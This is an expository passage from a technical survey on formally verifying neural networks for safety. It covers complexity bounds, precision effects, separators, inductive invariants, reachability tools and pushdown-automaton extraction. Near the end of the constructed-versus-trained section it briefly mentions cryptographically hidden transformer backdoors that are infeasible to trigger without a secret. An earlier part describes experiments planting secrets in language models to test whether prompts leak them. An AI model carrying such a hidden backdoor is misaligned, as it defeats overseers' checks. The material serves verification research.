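Hardware can also change the answer for this transformer. At that length, the averages for a solution and a near miss differ by less than $10^{-18}$, which is too little for even 64-bit floating point to distinguish, so a real copy of the transformer may accept different words, including much shorter ones. Sälzer and colleagues note that their main constructions also work if precision grows logarithmically with the input's length, but the precision of a fixed format doesn't grow.

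### A constant number of bits

With a constant number of bits, the question becomes decidable for state space models, and Alsmann and Lange bound the length of the shortest accepted word. A model with $L$ layers of $d$ numbers at $b$ bits each has at most $2^{Ldb}$ states. The cutting argument for finite automata therefore applies, and their bound, which includes some slack, is

$$2^{2Ldb} \text{ letters.}$$

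For two layers of 16 numbers at 16 bits, that is $2^{1024}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$.

A search can avoid storing an automaton of that size by guessing the right letters one at a time and remembering only the current state and the number of letters so far. For this model, these take 512 and 1,024 bits respectively. A standard theorem shows that a systematic search can replace the guessing if it uses roughly the square of the memory. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The search may still take too long, because it may have to go through exponentially many states.

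For diagonal models, whose matrix $A(x_t)$ is diagonal and may depend on the current letter, Alsmann and Lange prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. They translate formulas of a temporal logic into state space models that need only 6 bits per number. To express "$p$ holds until $q$ does", the model has to keep a value while $p$ holds and erase it otherwise, so the matrix must depend on the letter. If the matrix is the same for every letter, the problem is still in PSPACE, but the only lower bound they prove is NP-hardness when the number of bits is part of the input. The exact difficulty is open.

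Transformers need a separate argument because the number of keys and values they store grows with the input, even if each number has a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with unique-hard attention, in which each attention step copies the vector from the single position with the highest score. Ties are broken by taking either the leftmost or the rightmost position. These transformers recognise only regular languages, so each has an exact DFA, but that DFA can be enormous.

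Their four-bit example shows why. The transformer accepts words of the form

$$0000\,a_1\,\#\;0001\,a_2\,\#\;0010\,a_3\,\#\;\cdots\;1111\,a_{16}\,\#,$$

where each $a_i$ is one of three letters and there are rules about which letters may follow each other. At every # sign, attention finds the most recent earlier # sign and compares the four bits before each. The new number must be the old one plus 1. This holds if the rightmost 1s have turned into 0s, the next bit has changed from 0 to 1, and the bits further left are the same, as in the step from 0011 to 0100. The transformer also checks that the numbers begin at 0000 and end at 1111.

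The input contains the count, so the transformer doesn't have to store it and only checks neighbouring entries. Every accepted word has 16 blocks of six letters, or 96 letters. With $N$ bits, the length is $2^N(N+2)$. For $N = 20$, that is 23,068,672 letters, but the transformer grows only polynomially with $N$.

The full proof arranges many such sequences in rows. Attention can find the latest entry with the same number, which is the entry in the same column one row up, so the transformer can also enforce rules between rows. Each row can then represent a Turing machine's tape of $2^n$ cells, and the next row the same tape one step later. If that machine counts in binary from all 0s to all 1s, it takes at least $2^{2^n}$ steps. The shortest accepted word is therefore at least $2^{2^n}$ letters long, although the transformer's size is polynomial in $n$. This lower bound is about 4.3 billion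 for $n = 5$ and $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ for $n = 10$. An exact DFA must have more states than the shortest accepted word has letters, so it needs more than $2^{2^n}$ states.

Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any word is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same words. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input. The EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

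These figures are for unique-hard attention, which is more powerful than softmax attention at constant precision. Yang and colleagues show that for softmax attention, the answer depends on where the rounding happens. If the precision inside attention grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer can do everything that C-RASP can, and no algorithm can decide whether it accepts any word at all. If all numbers have constant precision, including those inside attention, the length of the shortest accepted word is at most exponential in the number of bits, the width and the depth. Such a transformer can detect that some earlier position has a given property, but it cannot pick out the most recent position that has it, which the four-bit example requires.

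The exponential length does occur, because with $p$ bits one layer can recognise the words that contain at least $2^p$ $a$'s, which for $p = 16$ means 65,536. The shortest such word has a short description, $a^{65{,}536}$. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* proves a polynomial bound for transformers when strings are compressed, so a checker that worked with such descriptions might need only much shorter inputs.

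| Model and precision | Does it accept any word? | Shortest accepted word, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| State space model, precision unlimited or logarithmic in the length | undecidable | no computable bound |
| Diagonal state space model, constant precision | PSPACE-complete | at most $2^{2Ldb}$ letters |
| Softmax transformer, logarithmic precision inside attention | undecidable | no computable bound |
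| Softmax transformer, constant precision throughout | decidable | exponential |
| Transformer with unique-hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete | doubly exponential |

### A hard limit on the input

Many deployed models have a context window, the largest number of symbols they can take in at once. If a system rejects all longer inputs and starts every call from the same state, checking every input up to the limit is a complete check of that system. This check doesn't require a completeness threshold or any assumption about what kind of machine the network is.

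The limit has to cover everything the system stores between calls. Suppose the unsafe network accepts at most 19 letters per call. If its count returns to 0 before each call, the system is safe, because $u^{20}$ doesn't fit in one call. If the count carries over, two calls with $u^{10}$ make it emit "unsafe".

A transformer that reads its own notes at the start of each call is an intermediate case. The notes take up part of the context window, so a check of all possible contexts covers each individual output, whatever the notes contain. The check doesn't cover properties of the whole session, such as "make at most 100 attempts", because the notes act as extra memory between calls.

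Even when input length is limited, checking every input can be infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols, there are about $10^{47}$ inputs of ten symbols. Alsmann and Lange prove that deciding whether a state space model accepts any word of at most $n$ letters is NP-complete if $n is written in unary, so that the size of the problem grows with $n$ rather than with its number of digits. For the proof, they build models whose accepted words are solutions to a puzzle. Each letter selects a column of a matrix, the state adds up the selected columns, and the model accepts if the sum equals a given target and no column occurs twice.

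Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, consider language models that must not reveal a secret. Anyone who has a leaking prompt can verify it quickly by running the model. Certifying that no prompt up to the length limit leaks is co-NP-complete if the model's output is deterministic. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt, no proof system gives every safe model a short, quickly checkable proof.

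Some restricted models are much easier. Suppose that all layers but the last look only at short stretches of text, and that the last has one attention head that covers the whole prompt. The head computes a weighted average $\sum b_i v_i / \sum b_i$. This average exceeds a threshold $\theta$ exactly when

$$\sum_i b_i (v_i - \theta) > 0,$$

so each position contributes its own term. An algorithm can find the worst prompt by working through the positions in order, remembering only the last few symbols. Feng and Stiller prove that this takes polynomial time for a fixed vocabulary, provided that the stretches grow at most logarithmically with the input and the final calculation is exact. With two layers that attend to the whole prompt, the problem is co-NP-complete again, even with one head in each.

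They also planted secrets in language models and recorded the responses to every prompt in small domains of 4,096 prompts. For 30 combinations of secret and model state, at least one prompt leaked the secret. Testing 256 randomly chosen prompts would miss every leak in an expected 41% of these cases. Rare leaks can easily produce a figure this high. If ten of the 4,096 prompts leak, 256 random checks miss all ten about 52% of the time.

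Complete checks can also give different verdicts. In one of 48 fine-tuned combinations, running the prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict, although repeating the single runs in the same order reproduced every output. The verdict may have changed because batching can alter the order of addition, which affects floating-point sums. Bergsträßer and colleagues' fixed-precision results also depend on a fixed order of evaluation. The finite machine in the hardware argument therefore consists of the weights, the number format and the way the computer carries out the calculations.

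### Constructed networks and trained ones

All these hardness results cover whole classes of networks, and the hard cases may be unlike anything training produces. The transformers in the EXPSPACE proof check huge counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open whether training can produce such models. They suggest looking for kinds of transformers that cannot encode large counters, since these might be easier to verify.

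Trained transformers learn some of the counting in these proofs, though not exactly. Sälzer and colleagues trained softmax transformers without position encodings to recognise words in which the number of $b$'s is at most the $k$-th power of the number of $a$'s, for $k$ from 1 to 5. The best models were at least 99% accurate on words of up to 500 letters, the length used in training, and 94% to 97% accurate on words of 501 to 1,000 letters. A network like this makes its first mistakes within a few hundred letters, so a tester can find some of them by random sampling at lengths far below those in the theorems.

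According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), trained transformers generalise well to longer inputs on the languages that constant-precision transformers can express. Yang and colleagues describe similar success, for example with training inputs of length 40 and test inputs of length 500, but add that performance inevitably degrades when inputs are long enough.

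For practical work, Alsmann and Lange recommend both translating the problem for an automatic solver and using methods that may fail to reach an answer. The hardness results do not rule out a method that proves many ordinary networks safe and returns "don't know" for the rest.

Such a method would help less against a network designed to resist analysis. Feng and Stiller cite 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, a transformer can contain a backdoor that others cannot feasibly trigger without knowing the secret input. That input can fit well within the context window, so a complete check would find it, but only by trying far more inputs than any computer could.

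## When can a finite abstraction prove safety at every depth, and how is that shown for a real network?

The hardness results rule out an algorithm that decides safety for every network, but a particular network may still have a short proof that covers inputs of every length. A finite automaton provides such a proof if it accepts every word the network accepts and no bad word. Sometimes no such automaton exists, and when one does, someone still has to show from the network's weights that the automaton accepts everything the network accepts.

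### When the bad words are regular

Suppose the network is safe and a DFA recognises the bad set $B$. Swapping the DFA's accepting and rejecting states gives an automaton that accepts exactly the words outside $B$. Because the network is safe, these include every word in $L(N)$. The automaton has as many states as the DFA for $B$, whatever the network does internally.

This is the case in the XML example from Khmelnitsky and colleagues, where a word is bad if it never closes some tag. With three tag names, eight states are enough, because the automaton only has to remember which names still need a closing tag. At every depth, this automaton over-approximates a network that recognises valid XML perfectly.

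However, anyone can write the automaton down without looking at the network, and it would be the same for an unsafe network. With this automaton, the inclusion $L(N) \subseteq L(A)$ holds exactly when the network accepts no bad word. So when the bad set is regular, a suitable automaton is easy to find, and the only hard part is proving the inclusion.

### When the bad words need counting

If $B$ is not regular, the set of words outside it isn't regular either, so no finite automaton can accept exactly that set. The automaton has to accept a language that contains all of $L(N)$ and no word in $B$, which is called a regular separator. *Regular Separability of One Counter Automata* (Czerwiński and Lasota, 2017) gives two examples for a system that produces the words $a^n b^n$.

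In the first, the system produces the words $a^n b^n$, and the bad words are $a^n b^{n+1}$, with one $b$ too many. A DFA with two states separates the two sets by checking whether the length of the word is even, since $a^n b^n$ has length $2n$ and $a^n b^{n+1}$ has length $2n+1$. This DFA also accepts words that the system never produces, such as $aaab$, but none of them is bad.

In the second example, the bad words are all $a^i b^j$ with $j > i$, and there is no separator. Suppose a DFA with $k$ states accepts every $a^n b^n$, including $a^k b^k$. While reading the $k$ $b$'s, it passes through $k+1$ states, counting the one it starts from, so some state occurs twice. Let $p$ be the number of $b$'s between the two occurrences. Repeating those $p$ letters leads to the same final state, so the DFA also accepts $a^k b^{k+p}$, which is a bad word.

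Adding states only moves the false alarm to a deeper word, so counterexample-guided refinement would never finish. For the same reason, no DFA could have proved that the LSTM Weiss and colleagues trained on $a^n b^n$ accepts only words with equally many $a$'s and $b$'s, even if the LSTM had counted perfectly.

Other kinds of proof can still work, such as one that runs the system alongside a monitor that counts the $a$'s minus the $b$'s. The system's counter and the monitor's start equal and stay equal after every letter unless the system rejects the word. The system accepts only at zero, so it never accepts a word with more $b$'s than $a$'s. "The two counters are equal" describes an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the initial state and that no transition leaves. But the set is infinite, and a finite automaton that reads only the input cannot track it.

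### Exact counts below n, remainders above

For a one-counter automaton and a regular bad set, Czerwiński and Lasota show that a particular kind of finite abstraction can always prove safety if the automaton is safe. Their $n$-approximation stores the exact count while it is below $n$, and only the remainder after division by $n$ once it reaches $n$. When a decrement would take the remainder below zero, the true count may have fallen below $n$ or only passed a higher multiple of $n$, so the abstraction allows both. It is therefore an over-approximation for every $n$.

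Whether the abstraction can prove safety may depend on $n$. The safe variant of the running example counts in steps of 2 and emits "unsafe" only at 21. If $n$ is even, even counts leave even remainders, so the abstraction never reaches 21. If $n = 3$, the counts 1 and 4 both leave remainder 1, so the abstraction does not separate even counts from odd ones and raises a false alarm. The same happens for every odd $n$.

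To show that some $n$ always works, Czerwiński and Lasota multiply the number of control states by the largest step of the counter to get $K$, and set $n = K!$. Suppose the $n$-approximation accepts a word that the machine itself rejects:

1. The abstraction's run can differ from a real one only by gaining or losing multiples of $n$ while the count is high.
2. On the way up to $n$, the real machine must return to some control state at a higher count. This gives a loop that raises the count by at most $K$. There is a similar loop on the way down.
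3. The size of each loop divides $K!$. Repeating the loops often enough therefore makes up any missing multiple of $n$, and the machine accepts a longer word.

So if the machine accepts no word, neither does the $n$-approximation. To include a regular bad set, we run its automaton alongside the machine and apply the same argument to the combination.

The theorem settles the question of existence, but its bound is too large to use in practice. For 21 control states and steps of 1, $n$ would be $21!$, about $5 \times 10^{19}$. If the machine is known, searching it up to its completeness threshold takes far less computation.

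### Can an algorithm tell whether a separator exists?

When both the system and the bad set need counters or stacks, it would help to know whether a finite automaton can prove safety before searching for one. Szymanski and Williams proved in 1976 that no algorithm can decide this for the languages of pushdown automata. Czerwiński and Lasota report that Kopczyński later proved the same for pushdown automata in which the input letter alone determines whether the stack grows or shrinks, as with opening and closing brackets.

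Czerwiński and Lasota prove that the problem is undecidable for one-counter automata and PSPACE-complete for one-counter nets, which cannot test the counter for zero during a run. A net can still recognise $a^n b^n$ by accepting only if the counter is zero at the end. The running example needs a zero test because $d$ has a different effect when the counter is 0.

For one-counter nets, it is decidable whether an automaton good enough for a safety proof exists, but undecidable whether a given net's language is regular, and so whether any DFA matches it exactly.

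A vector addition system with states, or VASS, has several counters that it can raise and lower but cannot test for zero. *An Approach to Regular Separability in Vector Addition Systems* (2020) solved some special cases, such as when one of the two languages comes from a one-counter net. Keskin and Meyer solved the general case in *On the Separability Problem of VASS Reachability Languages* (2024), with an algorithm that also computes a separator. Remainders matter here too, because it is enough to track one system's counters modulo a large number. The algorithm's running time can grow like the Ackermann function, faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, and they prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better.

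| Both languages come from | Can an algorithm decide whether a separator exists? |
|---|---|
| Pushdown automata | no |
| Pushdown automata whose letters determine the stack moves | no |
| One-counter automata | no |
| One-counter nets | yes (PSPACE-complete) |
| VASS that accept at exact counter values | yes, but in Ackermannian time |
| VASS that accept at or above given counter values | yes |

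In the last case, a separator exists whenever the two languages have no word in common. A property about whether a count reached 20 or more is therefore easier to handle than one about whether a count was exactly right.

All these results assume that someone has already described the network as a counter machine. A trained network comes as a list of weights.

### From an automaton to the weights

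To prove that an automaton $A$ with states $q$ and transition function $\delta$ accepts everything the network accepts, one can assign to each state $q$ a region $R_q$ of the network's state space. The regions may overlap. If $g$ is the network's transition function, they have to meet three conditions:

- The initial vector $h_0$ lies in the region of the initial state.
- For every state $q$ and letter $x$, the network moves every vector in $R_q$ to a vector in the region of the next state: $g(R_q, x) \subseteq R_{\delta(q,x)}$.
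- If $A$ rejects at $q$, the network accepts at no vector in $R_q$.

This is a simulation written in terms of regions, so it implies the inclusion.

If the property is just "never emit unsafe", a single region is enough. It must contain the initial vector and no unsafe vector, and no letter may take a vector inside the region to one outside it. Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, state these conditions for recurrent networks under the name "safe inductive invariant". The conditions do not depend on the length of the input, so a region that meets them proves safety on all words.

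A separator for the ideal machine doesn't establish these conditions for a trained network. The drifting counter with steps of 0.99 and 0.98 accepts $a^{50}b^{51}$, although a two-state automaton separates the language of the ideal counter it approximates from such words. No choice of regions can meet the conditions for this network, because the inclusion is false.

### Bounding a whole region

The extraction methods described earlier compute transitions from sampled vectors. A proof has to bound where the network can send *every* vector in a region. For example, take a leaky counter, which keeps 90% of its value at each step:

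$$h_t = \max(0,\; 0.9\,h_{t-1} + w(x_t)), \qquad w(u) = 1,\; w(d) = -1.$$

It starts at 0 and emits "unsafe" when its value is 8 or more. After it reads $u^n$, its value is $10(1 - 0.9^n)$, which first reaches 8 at $n = 16$, so $u^{16}$ is a witness.

We now divide the values into blocks of width 1. Omlin and Giles's method follows only the first vector to reach each block. The letter $u$ leads from 0 to 1, which is in the block from 1 to 2. From 1, it leads to 1.9, which is in the same block. The letter $d$ leads to 0 from either value. The method stops with two blocks, neither unsafe, and wrongly returns "safe".

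Interval arithmetic, which calculates with lower and upper bounds instead of single numbers, shows that $u$ maps the block $[1, 2)$ to $[1.9, 2.8)$. This interval overlaps two blocks, so the abstraction needs a transition to each. Repeating this step adds every block up to $[9, 10)$, and the alarm for $[8, 9)$ is real.

If the threshold is 20 instead, the same ten blocks prove the network safe. No letter leads out of them, because a value below 10 always goes to a value below $0.9 \cdot 10 + 1 = 10$. The single interval $[0, 10)$ is an inductive invariant, so it would also be enough to prove safety. The proof covers $u^n$ for every $n$, even though the network takes a different value after each $u$ in exact arithmetic.

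Real hardware rounds, so the region needs a margin larger than the rounding error. The interval $[0, 10.001]$ has a margin of 0.0001, because its largest value maps to 10.0009. The rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic at this size is about a millionth.

An extracted automaton can still be useful as a guess. We can attach a region to each of its states and check the three conditions with interval bounds, and the proof doesn't depend on how the automaton was found. In the leaky counter, the two-state automaton fails this check at $[1, 2)$ on the letter $u$.

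### An unbounded counter needs an unbounded region

A finite grid can cover the leaky counter's values because they stay below 10. An exact counter's values have no upper limit, so any finite set of regions that covers all reachable counts must include an unbounded one. If every region were bounded, there would be a largest count $M$ that any of them contained, and the word $u^{M+1}$ would take the count outside them all. Using smaller regions does not avoid this.

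An unbounded region does no harm if the unsafe output doesn't depend on how large the count is. Imagine a network with an exact counter $c$ and a leaky counter $h$. One output reports whether $c$ is zero, and another emits "unsafe" when $h$ reaches 20. The first output makes this an infinite-state model, but the single region

$$c \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le h < 10$$

proves that it never emits "unsafe". If the output depends on the difference between two counters, a region such as $-1 \le c_1 - c_2 \le 1$ can work in the same way, as long as no letter leads out of it. It is unbounded, but linear inequalities describe it.

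Proving the safe variant safe requires the parity of the count (whether it is even or odd), which linear inequalities over real numbers cannot express. Intervals and polytopes (regions with flat sides) are convex, so they contain every point between any two of their points. Any convex region that contains the counts 20 and 22 also contains 21, which is unsafe.

With trained weights, the parity argument may also be false. Suppose the safe variant adds 2.001 and subtracts 1.998, and emits "unsafe" when its value is within 0.5 of 21. Each $ud$ then adds 0.003. After 164 repetitions the value is 0.492, and ten more $u$'s bring it to 20.502, which is unsafe, after 338 letters in total. On short words the network behaves like the exact version, so a sample of short runs would support the even/odd partition. A bound over whole regions shows the problem in one step, because $u$ takes the interval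 $[-0.1, 0.1]$ around 0 to $[1.901, 2.101]$, which extends past the matching interval $[1.9, 2.1]$ around 2.

### Unrolling to a fixed length

Many methods for real weights avoid unbounded counters by fixing the number of steps. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods for recurrent networks mainly certify robustness (small changes to the input have only a limited effect on the output) over a fixed time horizon.

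*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) unrolls a recurrent ReLU network to a chosen length, as in bounded model checking, and proves that the unrolled network gives the same output as the original on every input sequence of that length. It then writes the unrolled network as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit gets a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. A solver either finds a violating run of the chosen length or proves that none exists.

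The check was tested on a network trained to keep a pendulum upright. For one limit on the angle, the solver found a three-step run from the upright position in which the network keeps pushing the same way and lets the pendulum fall. The check is exact for each length tested, up to eight steps, but gives no guarantee for longer runs.

Verification time rises quickly with the number of steps. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* compares three methods on a simulated lunar lander. The unrolling tool took more than two hours for five steps and reached the 10,000-second limit from six steps on. A more compact encoding handled ten steps in 23 to 37 minutes. Computing bounds on each unit first, which often shows that a ReLU is always on or always off, cut this to 7 to 9 minutes.

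### Propagating sets of states

Another approach starts with the set of possible initial states and computes a set that contains all possible states after one step, then after two, and so on. Boxes, which give each number a lower and an upper bound, are fast to compute but can be very loose. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* illustrates this with a small network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1:

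$$y_1 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1), \qquad y_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_t = \max(0,\; z_{t-1} + y_1 - y_2).$$

Here $y_1$ is never larger than $y_2$, so $z$ starts at 0 and stays there. But the box treats the two as independent, with $y_1$ anywhere from 0 to 1 and $y_2$ anywhere from 0 to 2. It therefore allows $z$ to grow by 1 at each step, with upper bounds of 1, 2, 3 and so on, which gives the abstraction an unbounded counter that the network doesn't have. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, one can replace $y_2$ with $x_1 + x_2$, and an exact calculation then gives $z = 0$ at every step.

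Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, use hybrid zonotopes, sets that can compactly represent a union of many convex pieces. These sets can describe the reachable states of a ReLU network exactly, but each step adds one binary variable for every unit that could be on or off. To limit the number of variables, the user can choose how many units to treat exactly. For each of the others, the method replaces the graph of the ReLU with a triangle that contains it. If a unit's input lies between $\alpha < 0$ and $\beta > 0$, its triangle has area $-\alpha\beta/2$, and the method treats the units with the largest triangles exactly. The result is an over-approximation whatever the user chooses, but it covers only the steps computed.

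### Inferring invariants

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid copying the network for each step. Their example is one ReLU unit that adds its input to its previous value, like the running example's counter, except that each input can be any number from −3 to 3. They want to show that the value stays below 16 for five steps.

Their method looks for a number $\alpha$ such that the value after $t$ steps is at most $\alpha t$. Here $\alpha = 3$ works. The bound holds at the start, and if the value is at most $3t$ after $t$ steps, it is at most $3(t+1)$ after one more input. After five steps, the value is therefore at most 15. The method checks each proposed bound with a feedforward network that contains a single copy of the update and takes $t$ as an extra input, so the network's size doesn't depend on the number of steps.

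The inequality holds at all times, but the conclusion doesn't, because the bound rises to 18 at the sixth step. For the running example, the corresponding bound is $h_t \le t$, which proves safety for 19 letters. Every query must include a time limit, so the method's guarantee is bounded in time. Only a bound that doesn't grow, such as the one with $\alpha = 0$ in the example with $z$, would extend the guarantee to all lengths. For the leaky counter, the best bound of this form is also $h_t \le t$, although the counter's value never exceeds 10.

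Jacoby and colleagues saw the same effect in networks trained to recognise speakers. They could prove fewer robustness properties as the time limit increased, because their bounds on the neurons' values grew with time while the values themselves usually didn't grow much. They proved 1,919 of 2,850 properties and got no answer for the other 931. But their method was very fast, checking a small network over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

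Zhang and colleagues studied networks trained on a decision-making task from neuroscience, in which a subject watches moving dots and then reports their direction. The task has distinct phases, each with a particular kind of input. They computed polytopes exactly for some steps and approximately afterwards, then looked for a region that the network cannot leave while the phase lasts. Such a region covers a phase of any length, but the task itself is fixed at 110 steps.

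Some methods do aim at all lengths. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, presented the first sound algorithm for unbounded verification of agents controlled by recurrent networks. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* extends this work and searches for an invariant from two directions:

- The minimal search starts with the initial states and adds the states reachable in one more step, until a step adds nothing new.
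- The maximal search starts with all possible states and applies the network repeatedly, until every state that remains satisfies the property. It also checks the states that the network reaches in the meantime.

For the leaky counter with a threshold of 20, the minimal search never finishes in exact arithmetic, because each additional $u$ produces a new value. The maximal search succeeds if it starts from a bounded range. From $[0, 100]$, the largest possible value falls to 91, then 82.9, and drops below 20 after 21 steps. Neither search succeeds on the safe variant, because the reachable counts keep increasing, and if all counts from 0 upwards are possible at the start, all remain possible after any number of steps.

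In the experiments, three networks had to keep a pole balanced on a cart forever, starting with the cart at the centre and the pole upright. For a network with two layers of 16 recurrent units, the tool proved this within 12 seconds for each of four limits on the angle. A network with one layer of 16 units violated all four. For one with 32 units, the tool proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds but timed out on two looser ones, which that proof also covers. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

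| Method | Largest reported test | Bounded in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling (Akintunde and colleagues) | 16 units, 8 steps | yes |
| Compact encoding with bounds (*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*) | two layers of 32 units, 10 steps | yes |
| Hybrid zonotopes (Zhang and Xu) | 10 units, 5 steps | yes |
| Bounds that grow with time (Jacoby and colleagues) | up to 8 memory units per layer, 20 steps; 180 steps on a smaller network | yes |
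| One invariant per phase (Zhang and colleagues) | 110 steps | not within a phase, but the task has a fixed length |
| Minimal and maximal invariants (*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*) | 32 units in total | no |

These tools can't handle most of the networks that count best. They work on ReLU networks, whereas an LSTM multiplies its memory cells by its gates, and Jacoby and colleagues left LSTMs and GRUs to future work. Transformers are harder still, because they store more vectors with every letter, so no region of fixed dimension can contain all their states. The existing unbounded proofs concern small controllers, and none of the experiments involved a network trained to count or match brackets.

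## Is it safer to extract a counter or pushdown automaton instead?

A one-counter or pushdown automaton has unbounded memory, so it can describe a counting rule exactly at every depth, which a finite automaton cannot do. Complete algorithms also exist for checking both kinds of automaton. Researchers have therefore tried to extract them from networks. A proof about the extracted automaton covers every depth, but it applies to the network only if the network keeps following the same rule on words deeper than those tested during extraction.

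### Checking a machine with a stack

A configuration of a pushdown automaton is its control state together with the contents of its stack. There are infinitely many configurations, but an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the machine can reach a bad one. This is possible because Büchi proved that the stack contents a pushdown automaton can reach form a regular language, so a finite automaton can represent them by reading the stack from top to bottom instead of the input.

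*Saturation algorithms for model-checking pushdown systems* (Carayol and Hague, 2014) describes the saturation algorithm, which Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler published in 1997. The algorithm starts with a finite automaton that accepts the bad configurations, and adds transitions until the finite automaton accepts every configuration that can lead to a bad one. It uses a single rule to add them. Suppose the pushdown automaton can go from control state $p$ to control state $q$ while replacing the top stack symbol $A$ with the string $w$. If the finite automaton has a path from $q$ to $s$ that reads $w$, the algorithm adds a transition from $p$ to $s$ that reads $A$.

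For example, suppose a machine reads one type of bracket and puts an $x$ on its stack for each open bracket. Its control state is meant to record whether the number of open brackets is even or odd.

| Control state | On "(" | On ")" with $x$ on top |
|---|---|---|
| even | adds $x$, goes to "odd" | removes $x$, goes to "odd" |
| odd | adds $x$, goes to "even" | removes $x$, goes to "even" |

The machine starts in "even" with an empty stack, and it is unsafe if it ever reaches "odd" with an empty stack. The symbol $\bot$ marks the bottom of the stack, so the algorithm starts with one transition, from "odd" to a final state on $\bot$. It then proceeds as follows:

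1. In "even", a closing bracket removes $x$ and leads to "odd". Here $w$ is empty, and the empty path leads from "odd" to "odd", so the rule adds a transition from "even" to "odd" on $x$. In the same way, it adds one from "odd" to "even" on $x$.
2. In "even" with an empty stack, an opening bracket leads to "odd" with the stack $x\bot$. From "odd", the automaton reads $x$ and goes to "even", which has no transition on $\bot$. The rule adds nothing.
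3. The remaining moves only give transitions that the automaton already has, so the algorithm stops.

The finished automaton accepts "even" with an odd number of $x$'s and "odd" with an even number. It does not accept the starting configuration, so the machine is safe at every depth.

Suppose instead that a closing bracket mistakenly leaves the state "odd" unchanged. The rule then adds a transition from "odd" to itself on $x$. Now $x\bot$ leads from "odd" to the final state, so step 2 adds a transition from "even" to the final state on $\bot$. The automaton accepts the starting configuration, so the machine is unsafe, and "()" is a witness.

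The algorithm needs only finitely many transitions because a pushdown automaton can read only the top of its stack. The transition from "even" to "odd" on $x$ means that the machine can start in "even" with $x$ on top, eventually remove that $x$, and end in "odd". Nothing further down the stack can affect this. Tools such as Moped use saturation to check recursive programs, whose stack holds the function calls that have not yet returned. Saturation also works for one-counter automata, since a counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol.

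### Properties with a stack of their own

Saturation can check any regular safety property, because running the property's finite automaton alongside the pushdown automaton adds no second stack.

If the property needs its own stack, the combined machine has two stacks, and no general algorithm can check such properties, just as with two counters. Visibly pushdown automata, which Alur and Madhusudan introduced in 2004, are an exception. In these automata, the input letter alone determines whether the machine adds to the stack, removes from it or leaves it alone. If the model and the property use the same letters for the same moves, their stacks always have the same height, and one stack of paired symbols can replace both.

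Extracting a counter or pushdown automaton makes some proofs possible that no finite automaton can provide. For example, if a system produces the words $a^n b^n$, no regular language contains all of them and excludes every word $a^i b^j$ with $j > i$. But if $a$ adds to the stack and $b$ removes from it, visibly pushdown automata can recognise both the set of produced words and the set of excluded words, and an algorithm can confirm that the two sets have no word in common.

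### Guessing how a sequence of automata continues

L* never finishes on a non-regular language, but the automata it builds along the way often follow a pattern. In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Yellin and Weiss used this pattern to extract grammars from ordinary recurrent networks. Earlier methods required a network with an external stack.

For a network trained on $a^n b^n$, an early automaton in the sequence accepts only $ab$, the next accepts $ab$ and $aabb$, and so on. Each automaton adds another copy of the pattern $ab$ to the previous one, inserted between an $a$ and a $b$. Yellin and Weiss's algorithm compares neighbouring automata, finds the pattern and where it was inserted, and turns this into a rule that can apply any number of times. It then converts the rules into a grammar, in this case $S \to aSb$ and $S \to ab$.

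Real sequences are noisier, because the network makes mistakes and L* sometimes adds several patterns at once. The algorithm therefore counts how often each pattern appears and ignores any that appears only once. For $a^n b^n$, the right pattern appeared 16 times in a sequence of 18 automata.

Yellin and Weiss tested the method on 15 languages. For each, they trained a small two-layer LSTM on words drawn from a set of 10,000, and gave L* up to 1,000 seconds. They then checked each extracted grammar by hand against the one that had generated the training words. Ten grammars were correct, one was partly correct and four were wrong.

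| Languages | Result | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $X^nY^n$, where $X$ and $Y$ are fixed strings or choices between single letters (4 languages) | correct | |
| $X^nY^n$ with a choice between longer strings, such as $ab$ or $cd$ (2) | incorrect | L* added the alternatives at different times |
| Brackets of two types and of four types (2) | correct | |
| Brackets of three types (1) | partly correct | some combinations appeared too rarely, and one wrong pattern appeared twice |
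| Brackets that are five letters long (1) | correct | |
| Brackets with alternative spellings (1) | incorrect | L* added the alternatives at different times |
| Two bracket types that must alternate, and brackets with neutral letters $a$, $b$, $c$ (3) | correct | |
| Brackets with $d$ or $abc$ as neutral insertions (1) | incorrect | the automata required a $d$ between brackets, and the patterns did not keep the brackets balanced |

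The algorithm provably recovers the rules if the sequence of automata follows a set of rules of this kind. But the theorem covers only the sequence, and a finite sequence doesn't determine what the network does next.

### A true proof about the wrong machine

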